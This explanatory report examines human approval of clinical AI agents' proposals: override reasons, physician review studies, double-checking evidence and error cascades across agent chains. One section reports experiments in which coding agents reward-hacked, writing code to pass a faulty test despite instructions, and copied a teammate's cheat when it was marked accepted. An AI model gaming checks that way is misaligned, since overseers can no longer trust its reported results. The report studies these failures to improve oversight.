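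The fault field separates three problems that a rejection count would mix together. A data fault means the agent had missing, wrong or outdated information. A reasoning fault means it had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion, for example by doubling the dose despite having the 9:10 result. A problem of fit means the proposal was sensible for most patients with those results but not for this one, perhaps because he had fallen twice while hurrying to the toilet. A data fault may need a better connection to the laboratory, a reasoning fault may need a change to the agent, and a problem of fit may need a conversation with the patient. Reviewers will sometimes be unsure which applies, so the field needs an "unclear" option.

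### The costs of writing reasons down

If the two typed entries and three selections take half a minute, completing them for 300 reviews a day would take two and a half hours of clinicians' time. Requiring the full record only for 30 rejected proposals would reduce that to 15 minutes. These figures are illustrative, but the time saved is a reason for a hospital not to require the same record for a diuretic as for a routine reminder.

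Free-text reasons can expose private information, depending on where they are stored or sent. Wright and colleagues did not collect them because their earlier work had found patients' protected information, and sometimes passwords, in such comments. Bodh's reason field raises the same problem because it puts free text in an audit log. CDS Hooks can also send a clinician's comment to the decision-support service, which may belong to an outside company. It would be safer to keep the full rationale in the patient's record and send the supplier only the code, the fault and the proposal version.

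A written reason for overriding an alert may help or hurt a doctor in court. Wright and colleagues note that a reason recorded at the time can document that the prescriber knew of a risk and had grounds for accepting it, but they had no outcome data showing that override reasons do this well. If a doctor writes that they will monitor the patient and never orders the monitoring, that record could hurt their defense more than a blank field would. A log showing that the doctor approved a dose without opening the latest kidney result could also be worse for the doctor than no record, though a patient harmed by that decision would have a strong interest in seeing it.

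Some menus needlessly risk false records by combining two claims in one option. One site in Wright and colleagues' study offered "Benefit outweighs risk/discussed with pt" as a single option. A doctor who selected it because the benefit outweighed the risk would also be recording a discussion with the patient, even if none had taken place. Each option should contain only one claim, and the software should not preselect any of them.

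Fear of litigation can also make recorded reasons less useful. A doctor may write "risks and benefits considered" because it sounds prudent, but it gives the pharmacist and the agent no information they can use. Hospitals can discourage this by asking for a fact and a decision, as in the diuretic record, and by explaining beforehand who can read the entry. Complaints about the software should go through a separate channel to the team that maintains it. Wright and colleagues recommend such a channel and want the team to reply to the clinicians who use it.

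### Whether approvals need reasons

CDS Hooks records reasons only for refusals. That made some sense for alerts, because overriding was both the easy choice and the one that needed justification. At an approval gate, the easy choice is to approve, and the same rule would make it even easier. A tired reviewer could approve 80 mg with one click but would have to complete a form to reject it.

Approvals also let missed errors reach the patient. If agent A made a reasoning mistake and the doctor approved its proposal, an investigator would want to know what the doctor looked at and why the dose seemed safe. A system that requires reasons only for rejections would have recorded neither.

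Requiring a paragraph for every approval would probably lead reviewers to enter stock phrases such as "physician approved override". A better minimum is the automatically recorded information plus one fact the reviewer selects to support the decision, such as "today's kidney result is stable". The software should check that the result exists and that the reviewer opened it. Rejecting a proposal should initially take no more effort than approving one, so the reviewer could stop it with a single code and add the text afterwards.

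Longer reasons are worth the time when an approval could cause serious harm, goes against a rule check or accepts a proposal similar to one that another reviewer rejected. For routine approvals, a hospital may learn more by rechecking a sample than by collecting thousands of written reasons. For example, in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), pharmacists who reviewed overrides of very severe interaction alerts made a recommendation in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. The same study found that one combination of blood thinners caused about half of the 38,409 alerts, which the hospital could learn by counting alerts, without asking anyone for a reason.

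## Do physicians catch the errors? Google's g-AMIE study and tests with planted mistakes

A hospital can learn from a recorded reason what a reviewer was thinking, but not what the reviewer missed. Counting missed errors requires knowing which of the AI's proposals were wrong. Researchers have done this by using invented patients whose diagnoses they already know, and by planting mistakes in an AI's drafts before a physician reads them.

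### An AI takes the history and a physician signs

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used invented patients in their study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Google's experimental chatbot for medical consultations is called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Its "guardrailed" version, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but must not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis for that patient or a recommendation about their care. A primary care physician later reviews the case and decides what the patient will be told.

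g-AMIE uses three agents. The first asks the patient questions, broadly at first and then to test a short list of possible diagnoses. The second reads each reply before it goes out and rewrites any that contain advice, up to three times. The third turns the finished conversation into a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities yet.

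The physician works in a review screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The note is divided into what the patient reports, what someone has measured or observed, the assessment and the plan. The physician can edit the note and the draft, then either send the message or send a standard one arranging a follow-up consultation.

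This is an approval gate, but the screen has no button for returning a draft to g-AMIE with a correction. In interviews after the study, physicians also wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient themselves. They can check a claim in the note against the patient's words in the transcript, but the screen has no separate view of the hospital record, so a result like the 9:10 kidney test in the heart-failure case would not appear there.

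### Sixty cases and three kinds of interviewer

Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers followed the same no-advice rule and also wrote a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as though they were responsible for the patient's outcome. Another 19 physicians rated the results, including the notes before and after editing.

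| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, by an automated rating | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis better after the reviewer's edits | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Reviewers accepted the same share of messages from g-AMIE as from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right much more often. A message with the wrong leading diagnosis can still be safe to send if it recommends the right tests. But a hospital that tracked only acceptance would have rated the two sources equally good. Agreement rates from real prescribing, such as those in Utah's pilots, need to be read with the same caution.

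Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study of AMIE. The comparison is across two experiments because no physician in the new study carried out a full consultation. The saving over a spoken visit could be smaller, since typing is slow. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were much longer, and they found the reading and editing hard work.

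### What the edits changed

The researchers kept the versions of each note from before and after review, so they could measure the effect of the reviewers' edits. In g-AMIE's 60 cases, the edits improved the diagnosis in four, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43. In the care plans, edits tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests and improve its follow-up advice.

Across all the interviewers, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. But the independent physicians found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans, and they judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

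g-AMIE sometimes misstated what the patient had said. In one case it missed pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues conclude from a qualitative reading of the edits that reviewers did consistently correct such errors. A reviewer can check a misreported symptom against the transcript in seconds, but has nothing on the screen that can settle whether the second diagnosis on a list should have been first.

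The way quality was measured may explain some of the poor results. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's notes, often by deleting the justification for the diagnosis, and the independent physicians may have rated the notes lower for that. Some reviewers were writing with billing or the next clinician in mind. Others added emergency advice, whose value is a matter of opinion. The reviewers also had no training for the task.

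Chance could also make good drafts appear to get worse. Ratings vary by chance, so a draft that scored very well at first will tend to score lower the second time, even if the reviewer didn't make it worse. This effect, called regression to the mean, would be largest for g-AMIE because its drafts started with the highest scores.

The setting limits the study too. The patients were actors, nobody could examine them, and a careless review could not harm anyone. The human interviewers followed an unfamiliar rule without training, so the table is not a fair ranking of professions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the work.

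g-AMIE also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has since superseded. A stronger model would probably leave reviewers fewer errors to correct and more good work to spoil. The study therefore can't show what the same physicians would add to a current system, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to add more.

### One hundred real patients, with a physician watching

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston then tested AMIE with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who each completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. This version ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 models and, unlike g-AMIE, told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, before their physician had read any of it.

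As a safeguard, one of seven internists watched each chat live through screen sharing. The internist had to interrupt if the patient asked to stop, if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused serious distress, or if there was potential for clinical harm. Afterwards, the internist talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. This human-on-the-loop arrangement had no approval gate.

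The supervisors stopped none of the chats but spoke up in a few. The March 2026 preprint reports three cases: one supervisor checked symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October, and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives its count as one hallucination and five clinical clarifications. By these counts, supervisors spoke up in roughly 3% to 6% of the 98 chats that the researchers analysed.

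None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is reassuring about common dangers but is little evidence against rare ones. If one chat in 50 were dangerous enough to stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 13% (0.98^100), and if the rate were one in 200, it would be 61%. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

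The appointment was a weaker second check than it sounds, because in 16 of the 60 visits for which clinicians returned surveys, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, one clinician considered a chat somewhat harmful because its mention of lymphoma might have made the patient anxious. The live supervisor had no reason to stop that chat under the four criteria, but a physician at an approval gate could have removed the word before the patient saw it.

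Live supervision also takes a physician's attention for the whole chat, so it saves no time. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every chatbot reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. A doctor must still be available whenever a patient is typing.

### Planted mistakes

Unlike the two AMIE studies, an experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, deliberately put errors in front of physicians. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics each read 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the errors remained in the replies the physicians chose to send.

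The physicians missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, so an error would have gone out to a patient after roughly 53 of the 80 reviews. Medical Economics calls the missed mistakes critical. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch, because a physician can improve the greeting and leave the wrong advice below it.

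This was a small simulation in which more than one draft in five was faulty, a much higher rate than a good system should have. Physicians might read more carefully when the patient is real, or less carefully after 200 sound drafts in a row.

Clinicians don't accept every AI draft in live use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York who used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts over about ten months. That figure doesn't show that they rejected the bad drafts, because the software wrote one for every message, including the 80% that received no reply at all. Faulty drafts also take up doctors' time when they are caught. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, in which the time doctors spent on mistakes in the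 drafts could cancel out the convenience.

Wrong advice can also worsen a physician's own judgement. In a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians diagnosed written cases using systematically biased AI recommendations. Their accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. Adding an explanation to the proposal may therefore not be enough to make an approval gate safe. The title of a more recent reader study states both the benefit and the risk: *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

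The best evidence that physicians do catch AI errors comes from lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The researchers counted 12 readings, or 0.2% of the assisted readings, as harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

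The AI was right in most of the pathology trial's 5,264 readings, so those readings could not have caused this harm. The 12 harmful cases were 10% of the AI's 120 wrong answers. That is still far lower than the two-thirds of errors that physicians missed in the message study, but the rates aren't directly comparable. The message study's rate includes every error that a physician left in place, while the pathology trial's includes only cases that met a strict definition of harm.

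Part of the difference may also be that reading slides is the pathologists' ordinary job, and they had the slide in front of them regardless of the AI's output. Someone reading a fluent reply to a patient has to notice a problem before looking for evidence against the reply. The g-AMIE reviewers' success with misreported symptoms fits this explanation, because they had the transcript beside the note.

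### Can a weaker reviewer help?

These results bear on a dispute over whether physician review protects patients. Bitterman, who co-wrote a 2024 study of AI-drafted replies to patients, told Medical Xpress (2024) that a human in the loop is "an essential safety step" but not a solution by itself. She also wanted the AI to be monitored and the clinicians who supervise it to be trained. The opposing argument is that once an AI is better than its reviewer, the reviewer will tend to overrule its correct recommendations and approve its wrong ones.

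Microsoft's diagnostic study, published in *Science* in October 2026, is the most striking evidence for the second view. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and challenge each other's conclusions. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the results:

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
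|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% correct | 36.1% correct |
| 325 emergency patients whom a hospital admitted | 80.3% correct | 46.8% correct |

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians in an earlier version of the study had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The new version let physicians use reference materials, which raised their score on the hard cases from 22% to 36%, still far below the AI system's. The physicians still worked alone, and none were specialists. Hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. The same report gives a score of 78.9% for GPT-5 with only a short prompt, so most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, not the panel of agents.

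The test also scored only the diagnosis. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that the test did not assess whether the treatment would have been safe, and that software could make up an answer when a patient's file lacked one.

A more basic limitation for the dispute about review is that no physician in the study reviewed MAI-DxO's answers, and the published averages don't show how often one could have corrected them. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO's 83.2% is about 253 right answers and 51 wrong ones. A physician with the average score would get about 110 right. That physician could in principle correct anywhere from none to all of the AI's 51 errors, depending on how many of those cases were among the 110.

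Microsoft's next study may make this clearer. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess who agree to take part will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions.

Reviewers can also stop a wrong action without finding the right diagnosis. In the heart-failure case, the doctor only had to see a kidney result that agent A did not have. A better diagnostician working from the 8:00 record, which lacked that result, would not have had that reason to stop.

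### What happens as the AI improves

Whether review raises average accuracy depends on three quantities. Call the share of proposals that are wrong *e*, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects *c*, and the share of correct proposals that the reviewer spoils *s*. Review helps on average when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

Suppose a reviewer corrects a third of errors, as in the message study, and spoils 2% of good proposals, a figure chosen for illustration. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer corrects 6.7 proposals in every 100 and spoils 1.6. If the AI improves and is wrong only 5% of the time, a reviewer working at the same rates corrects 1.7 and spoils 1.9, so the review now does slightly more harm than good.

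The g-AMIE result fits this pattern, with four diagnoses improved and 13 worsened. Trials that give physicians an AI assistant have less clear-cut results. According to *AI Consilium*, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about patient care but took longer, and they did not necessarily beat GPT-4 alone.

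In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues had the AI give its opinion either before or after the physician. Physicians diagnosed better with either order than with ordinary reference materials, and again physician and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. Having the AI go second resembles having reviewers record their judgement before they see the AI's proposal, so that method is at least compatible with better diagnosis.

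Testing whether an approval gate helps requires comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer. On that comparison, the evidence that review improves average diagnostic accuracy is weak, though the trials also don't show that physicians make the AI worse. People often cite these trials as support for human oversight because doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but that result doesn't show whether the doctors improved on the AI.

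The harm a reviewer can do also depends on what the approval step allows. Rewriting a correct diagnosis may put a wrong one in the record, while questioning it and asking for a follow-up visit takes more of the patient's time but leaves the correct diagnosis available. As an AI gets stronger, there is a good case for making it easy for reviewers to question or hold its answers, and for asking them for evidence before they replace one.

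### The rare dangerous error

Average accuracy treats every mistake as equal. A missed heart attack and an unnecessary blood test both count as one error, though a patient may die of the first. An invented example with 1,000 proposals shows how far this can mislead:

| Who decides | Errors left | Dangerous errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 50 | 5 |
| The AI with a reviewer who corrects 25 minor errors | 25 | 5 |
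| The AI with a reviewer who corrects the 5 dangerous errors and adds 20 minor ones | 65 | 0 |

The last reviewer lowers average accuracy but is the only one who prevents serious harm. A study that reported only accuracy would support removing that reviewer.

It is uncertain whether real physicians resemble that reviewer, but Google DeepMind's tests of a newer system, its "AI co-clinician", offer some evidence that they do. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that the system made one critical error in 98 primary care queries, and that physicians preferred its answers to those of other leading tools. But in 120 simulated video visits, experienced physicians were better at spotting critical warning signs and at physical examination. A system can therefore give the better answer on most questions and still be worse than physicians at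 noticing an emergency.

An independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, found a similar weakness early in 2026. The tool underestimated the urgency of more than half of the scenarios that physicians considered emergencies, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* from Becker's Behavioral Health. Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who was not involved in the research, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* that such models were "least safe at the clinical extremes". The test covered only one product, which OpenAI may have improved since.

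g-AMIE points the other way. It asked about 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Those clinicians had less experience than the physicians in DeepMind's video visits, and they were typing under an unfamiliar rule. Asking about a symptom is also easier for software than noticing that someone on a video call looks seriously ill.

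All of these tests compare how well physicians and AI find warning signs on their own, so they don't show how many dangerous errors a physician catches when an AI has already written a plausible answer. The planted-error study comes closest to measuring this, and its physicians missed most of the planted errors. Reviewers who are good at recognising emergencies may therefore lose some of that advantage when deciding whether to approve an AI's recommendation, particularly if they see only the AI's summary.

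### Measuring the reviewers

A hospital can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by planting faulty proposals in the queue, since it knows in advance which ones are wrong. Waiting for natural errors takes too long. If one proposal in 100 contained a critical error, reviewers would have to handle about 2,000 proposals to encounter 20 such errors, and someone would still have to find out which proposals contained them.

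The software would have to block each planted proposal after the reviewer's decision, so that an approved one could never reach a pharmacy or a patient. The planted faults should include obvious ones, like the wrong patient's name, and ones that reviewers are likely to miss, such as a plausible dose based on an outdated result. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not which proposals are planted. The hospital should use the results to change the screen or the workload before blaming individuals.

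Tests with planted errors don't measure how often reviewers make good proposals worse. To measure that, a second clinician would have to compare a sample of original and edited proposals without knowing which was which. The hospital should then report four numbers separately: minor errors caught, dangerous errors caught, good proposals that reviewers made slightly worse, and good proposals that they made dangerous. If reviewers rarely catch a planted dosing error even with the latest results on the screen, asking them to sign more proposals will not make patients safer.

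## Double checks in medication safety and chains of approval

If one reviewer misses many errors, an obvious remedy is to add another. Hospitals have double-checked drugs this way for decades, and researchers have measured how well it works.

In a hospital, a physician usually writes a drug order, a pharmacist verifies it, and a nurse checks the drug against the order and the patient before giving it. For high-risk drugs such as opioids and chemotherapy, many hospitals require two nurses to make that last check.

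These people catch different mistakes. In the heart-failure case, a pharmacist who looked up the latest kidney result could question an order for 80 mg of furosemide. Two nurses comparing the tablets with the order would see 80 mg on both and carry on, because their check can only catch tablets that don't match the order.

### What a second nurse adds

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 hospital studies. They rated only three as good quality, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients. These are the main comparisons of double with single checking:

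| Setting | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three Australian geriatric wards, 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers, 2.98 with one | Some errors counted only if staff reported them |
| US hospital, 5,238 insulin injections | No significant difference after allowing for repeated doses by the same nurse | Researchers counted errors differently in the two groups |
| Simulated patient, 43 pairs of nurses | Wrong dose noticed by 33% with a double check, 9% without; wrong drug by 100% and 54% | The two groups gave different drugs |
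| Finnish hospital, 1,058 doses | Odds of an error 56% lower with two checkers | Nobody assigned the checks at random |
| 12 rural US hospitals | 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite double checks, 16 of 23 with single checks | Very few errors |

Most of these results favour double checking, but Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites them as showing that double checking "is not an effective intervention", a stronger claim than they made. By contrast, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep independent double checks but use them selectively.

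Westbrook and colleagues' *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) draws on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses completed one for more than nine in ten. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Where policy required double checks, they were not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors.

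When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have paid more attention to a check they had chosen to make, or the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful anyway. The study was observational, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

Simulations show that a completed double check can involve very little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were still correctable when the nurses did their double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step with each other without noticing the error.

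### Independent and informed second checks

In an independent check, the second person works out the answer before seeing the first person's. Suppose a nurse draws up 4 ml of a drug and asks a colleague, "Is this 4 ml?" The colleague can confirm the volume in the syringe, but will probably miss an error in the calculation that led to 4 ml. A colleague who reads the order and calculates the volume alone has a chance of catching an error in either the calculation or the volume drawn up. In the simulated-patient trial that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses found both planted errors more often when they checked independently.

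In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to look for misrouted trains. Independent checking again produced more accurate answers than collaborative checking. Participants were better at matching one piece of information against another than at tasks requiring analysis. Deciding whether a dose suits a patient is closer to analysis, so results from label-matching may overstate how well an approval gate would work.

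People may also try less hard when someone else shares the job, an effect known as social loafing. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. When people worked in pairs and expected to be assessed only as a team, each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. When people in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, each monitored as well as people working alone, and pairs performed better than one person.

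A machine can have this effect too. In an experiment summarised in Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023), people inspecting boards with a robot partner found an average of 3.3 defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. A doctor who reads that a proposal has passed all five of ClinGuard's checks might likewise review it less closely.

A second doctor's check is independent only if that doctor reads the patient's record and chooses a dose before seeing agent A's proposal or the first doctor's decision. If both doctors have read the proposal, their checks are not independent, even if they never speak to each other, because the same text has influenced both.

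### The arithmetic of adding reviewers

The share of errors that gets past two reviewers is

*m*₁ × *m*₂

where *m*₁ is the share of all errors that the first reviewer misses, and *m*₂ is the share of those missed errors that the second reviewer also misses. With 1,000 errors and a first reviewer who would catch 60% working alone, the possibilities include:

| Arrangement | Missed by the first reviewer | Then caught by the second | Missed by both |
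|---|---|---|---|
| No second reviewer | 400 | 0 | 400 (40%) |
| Each catches 60%, independently | 400 | 240 | 160 (16%) |
| The second catches only 20% of what the first missed | 400 | 80 | 320 (32%) |
| Each catches 25% fewer because the other is there, so 45%, independently | 550 | 248 | 302 (30%) |

The second reviewer in the third row might be as skilled as the one in the second row. The errors left after one review tend to be harder to catch, and some are invisible to every reviewer. If the approval screen doesn't show the 9:10 kidney result, a second doctor using the same screen won't see it either. A hospital therefore can't estimate *m*₂ from how often the second reviewer catches errors in general. It has to plant faulty proposals and count how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one finds.

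More reviewers also reject more good proposals. If each of three reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of the sound proposals they see, about 86% (0.95³) pass all three, and the reviewers stop about 14%. Some of those will be approved after revision, but a patient who needs more diuretic before leaving at noon may not have time for a second attempt.

Multiplying the miss rates works only when both reviewers check the same proposal for the same errors. In a cascade, each proposal usually gets only one check, because one person approves the dose, another the blood test and a third the message. Suppose 10% of each agent's proposals are wrong and each reviewer catches and corrects 60% of the wrong ones. Then 4% of proposals at each step are wrong but approved. If errors at different steps are unrelated, the chance that a three-step plan with three reviewers contains at least one approved error is 1 −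 0.96³, or about 11.5%, compared with 4% for a single proposal with one reviewer.

### How an approved error becomes a trusted input

Errors at different steps are often related because each agent builds on the earlier steps. If the doctor approves 80 mg without opening the new kidney result, agent B receives "furosemide 80 mg, approved" and plans a blood test to suit that dose. Agent C then writes a message that matches both. A later reviewer who compares the dose, the test and the message will find that they agree, and may take this as a sign that the dose is right.

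*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading reliability failure. It cites a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The risk is greater when all agents run on the same model, because they are likely to miss the same errors.

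Some medical designs have this weakness. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that share one underlying model and handle diagnosis, treatment and learning from past cases. The diagnostic agent passes on a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which gives the treatment agent some room to disagree. But the learning agent counts a case as a success, and uses it as training data, if clinicians adopted more than 80% of the recommendations and the patient did well. A wrong recommendation that a clinician approved and that happened to do no harm could therefore influence the treatment of later patients.

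An error can also go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of general-purpose agents and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it. A chain of three approvals could easily end before such an error became visible.

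*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) measured how a wrong suggestion affects a group of agents. The researchers simulated consultations from exam-style cases, with GPT-4.1 playing the doctor, patient and specialist. Another agent played a human adviser and added a hint at the point where the doctor agent's diagnosis had been least stable. Across 50 cases, the doctor agent was right 50% of the time without a hint, 60% with a correct hint and reasons, and 48% with a wrong one.

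The drop to 48% is only one case. Accuracy fell further, from 60% to 32%, in a set of 25 cases where a wrong hint came during the patient interview. Even correct hints made the doctor agent more likely to settle on a diagnosis early and sometimes skip the specialist. A reviewer's comment therefore needs the same care as an agent's output, because downstream agents may simply adopt it. The experiment tested one older model at deliberately chosen vulnerable moments, so its figures do not estimate how often this would happen in a hospital.

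The way agents share information also affects how errors spread. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reports that in a study called MedSentry, systems in which all agents drew on a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascading errors, while decentralised systems contained local errors. The survey also cites work in which structured peer review among agents reduced ethical violations by 89%. Adding agents can therefore reduce errors if their job is to question earlier work and not just build on it.

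### When agents copy a teammate's cheat

Approval can encourage bad behaviour in other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check. The agents received programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. They had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete properly.

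In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The model that Vaid used most, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Its behaviour changed with what was in the record:

| Contents of the record | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
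| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so the exact differences between them mean little. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. "Partial protection" might be fairer, since 34% is far below 94% but also far above the 4% among agents whose record contained only honest work. The rejected code still showed the next agent a method that would pass the test.

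An honest teammate's warning about the faulty test worked much better before the cheat was marked as accepted than after. With the warning posted, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. In a hospital, a pharmacist's objection should therefore reach the other agents before they see the proposal marked as approved.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect was also weaker when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. After a handover, the figures were 39% and 32%.

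These results apply only partly to clinical work. Every task was a programming problem that an agent could not pass honestly, and the agents copied a forbidden shortcut. Vaid's experiments don't show that agent B would copy a mistaken furosemide dose, which is not a shortcut. The nearest clinical equivalent is probably paperwork that has to pass an automated check. If one agent got a referral through ClinGuard by marking a missing screening form as complete, other agents that saw the accepted referral might do the same.

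The experiments also raise a problem for lossless rejection in the second sense, where the system keeps rejected work. Investigators and agent A can use that work, but agents working on other patients don't need it and could imitate it. It would be sensible to keep rejected proposals out of any record that all agents read, though Vaid has not yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

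### Approving each step or the whole plan

Approving a plan step by step can leave nobody responsible for judging it as a whole. Suppose a doctor approves doubling a patient's dose to 80 mg, assuming that someone will check his kidneys within a few days. A nurse approves the blood test for the following week because that is the ward's usual interval. A colleague approves the message because it gives the right dose and date. Each decision is defensible, but nobody has decided that the patient can safely take the doubled dose for a week without a test.

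The alternative is to let all three agents draft first and have one clinician review the bundle:

| | Review at each step | One review of the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | One proposal | The dose, test and message together |
| An error in the dose | The reviewer can stop it before other agents build on it | Two more drafts already depend on it |
| Sound plans stopped, if each decision wrongly rejects 5% | 14% | 5% |
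| Times the work waits | Up to three | One |
| Main danger | Nobody judges the whole plan | One careless click releases everything |

The 5% for the bundle is probably too low, because a longer proposal gives the reviewer more to object to. The reviewer may also read it less thoroughly. Neither the double-checking studies nor the agent experiments compared the two arrangements, so anyone choosing between them has to reason from the particular task.

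For a short, closely connected plan like the discharge, reviewing everything as a bundle seems better, as long as the reviewer can decide on each item separately. The doctor could then refuse the dose, keep the blood test and move it forward. The message should still wait for a brief final check that nothing has changed, because nobody can take it back once the patient has read it. Stepwise review makes more sense when an early decision, such as whether the patient should go home, determines most of the later work.

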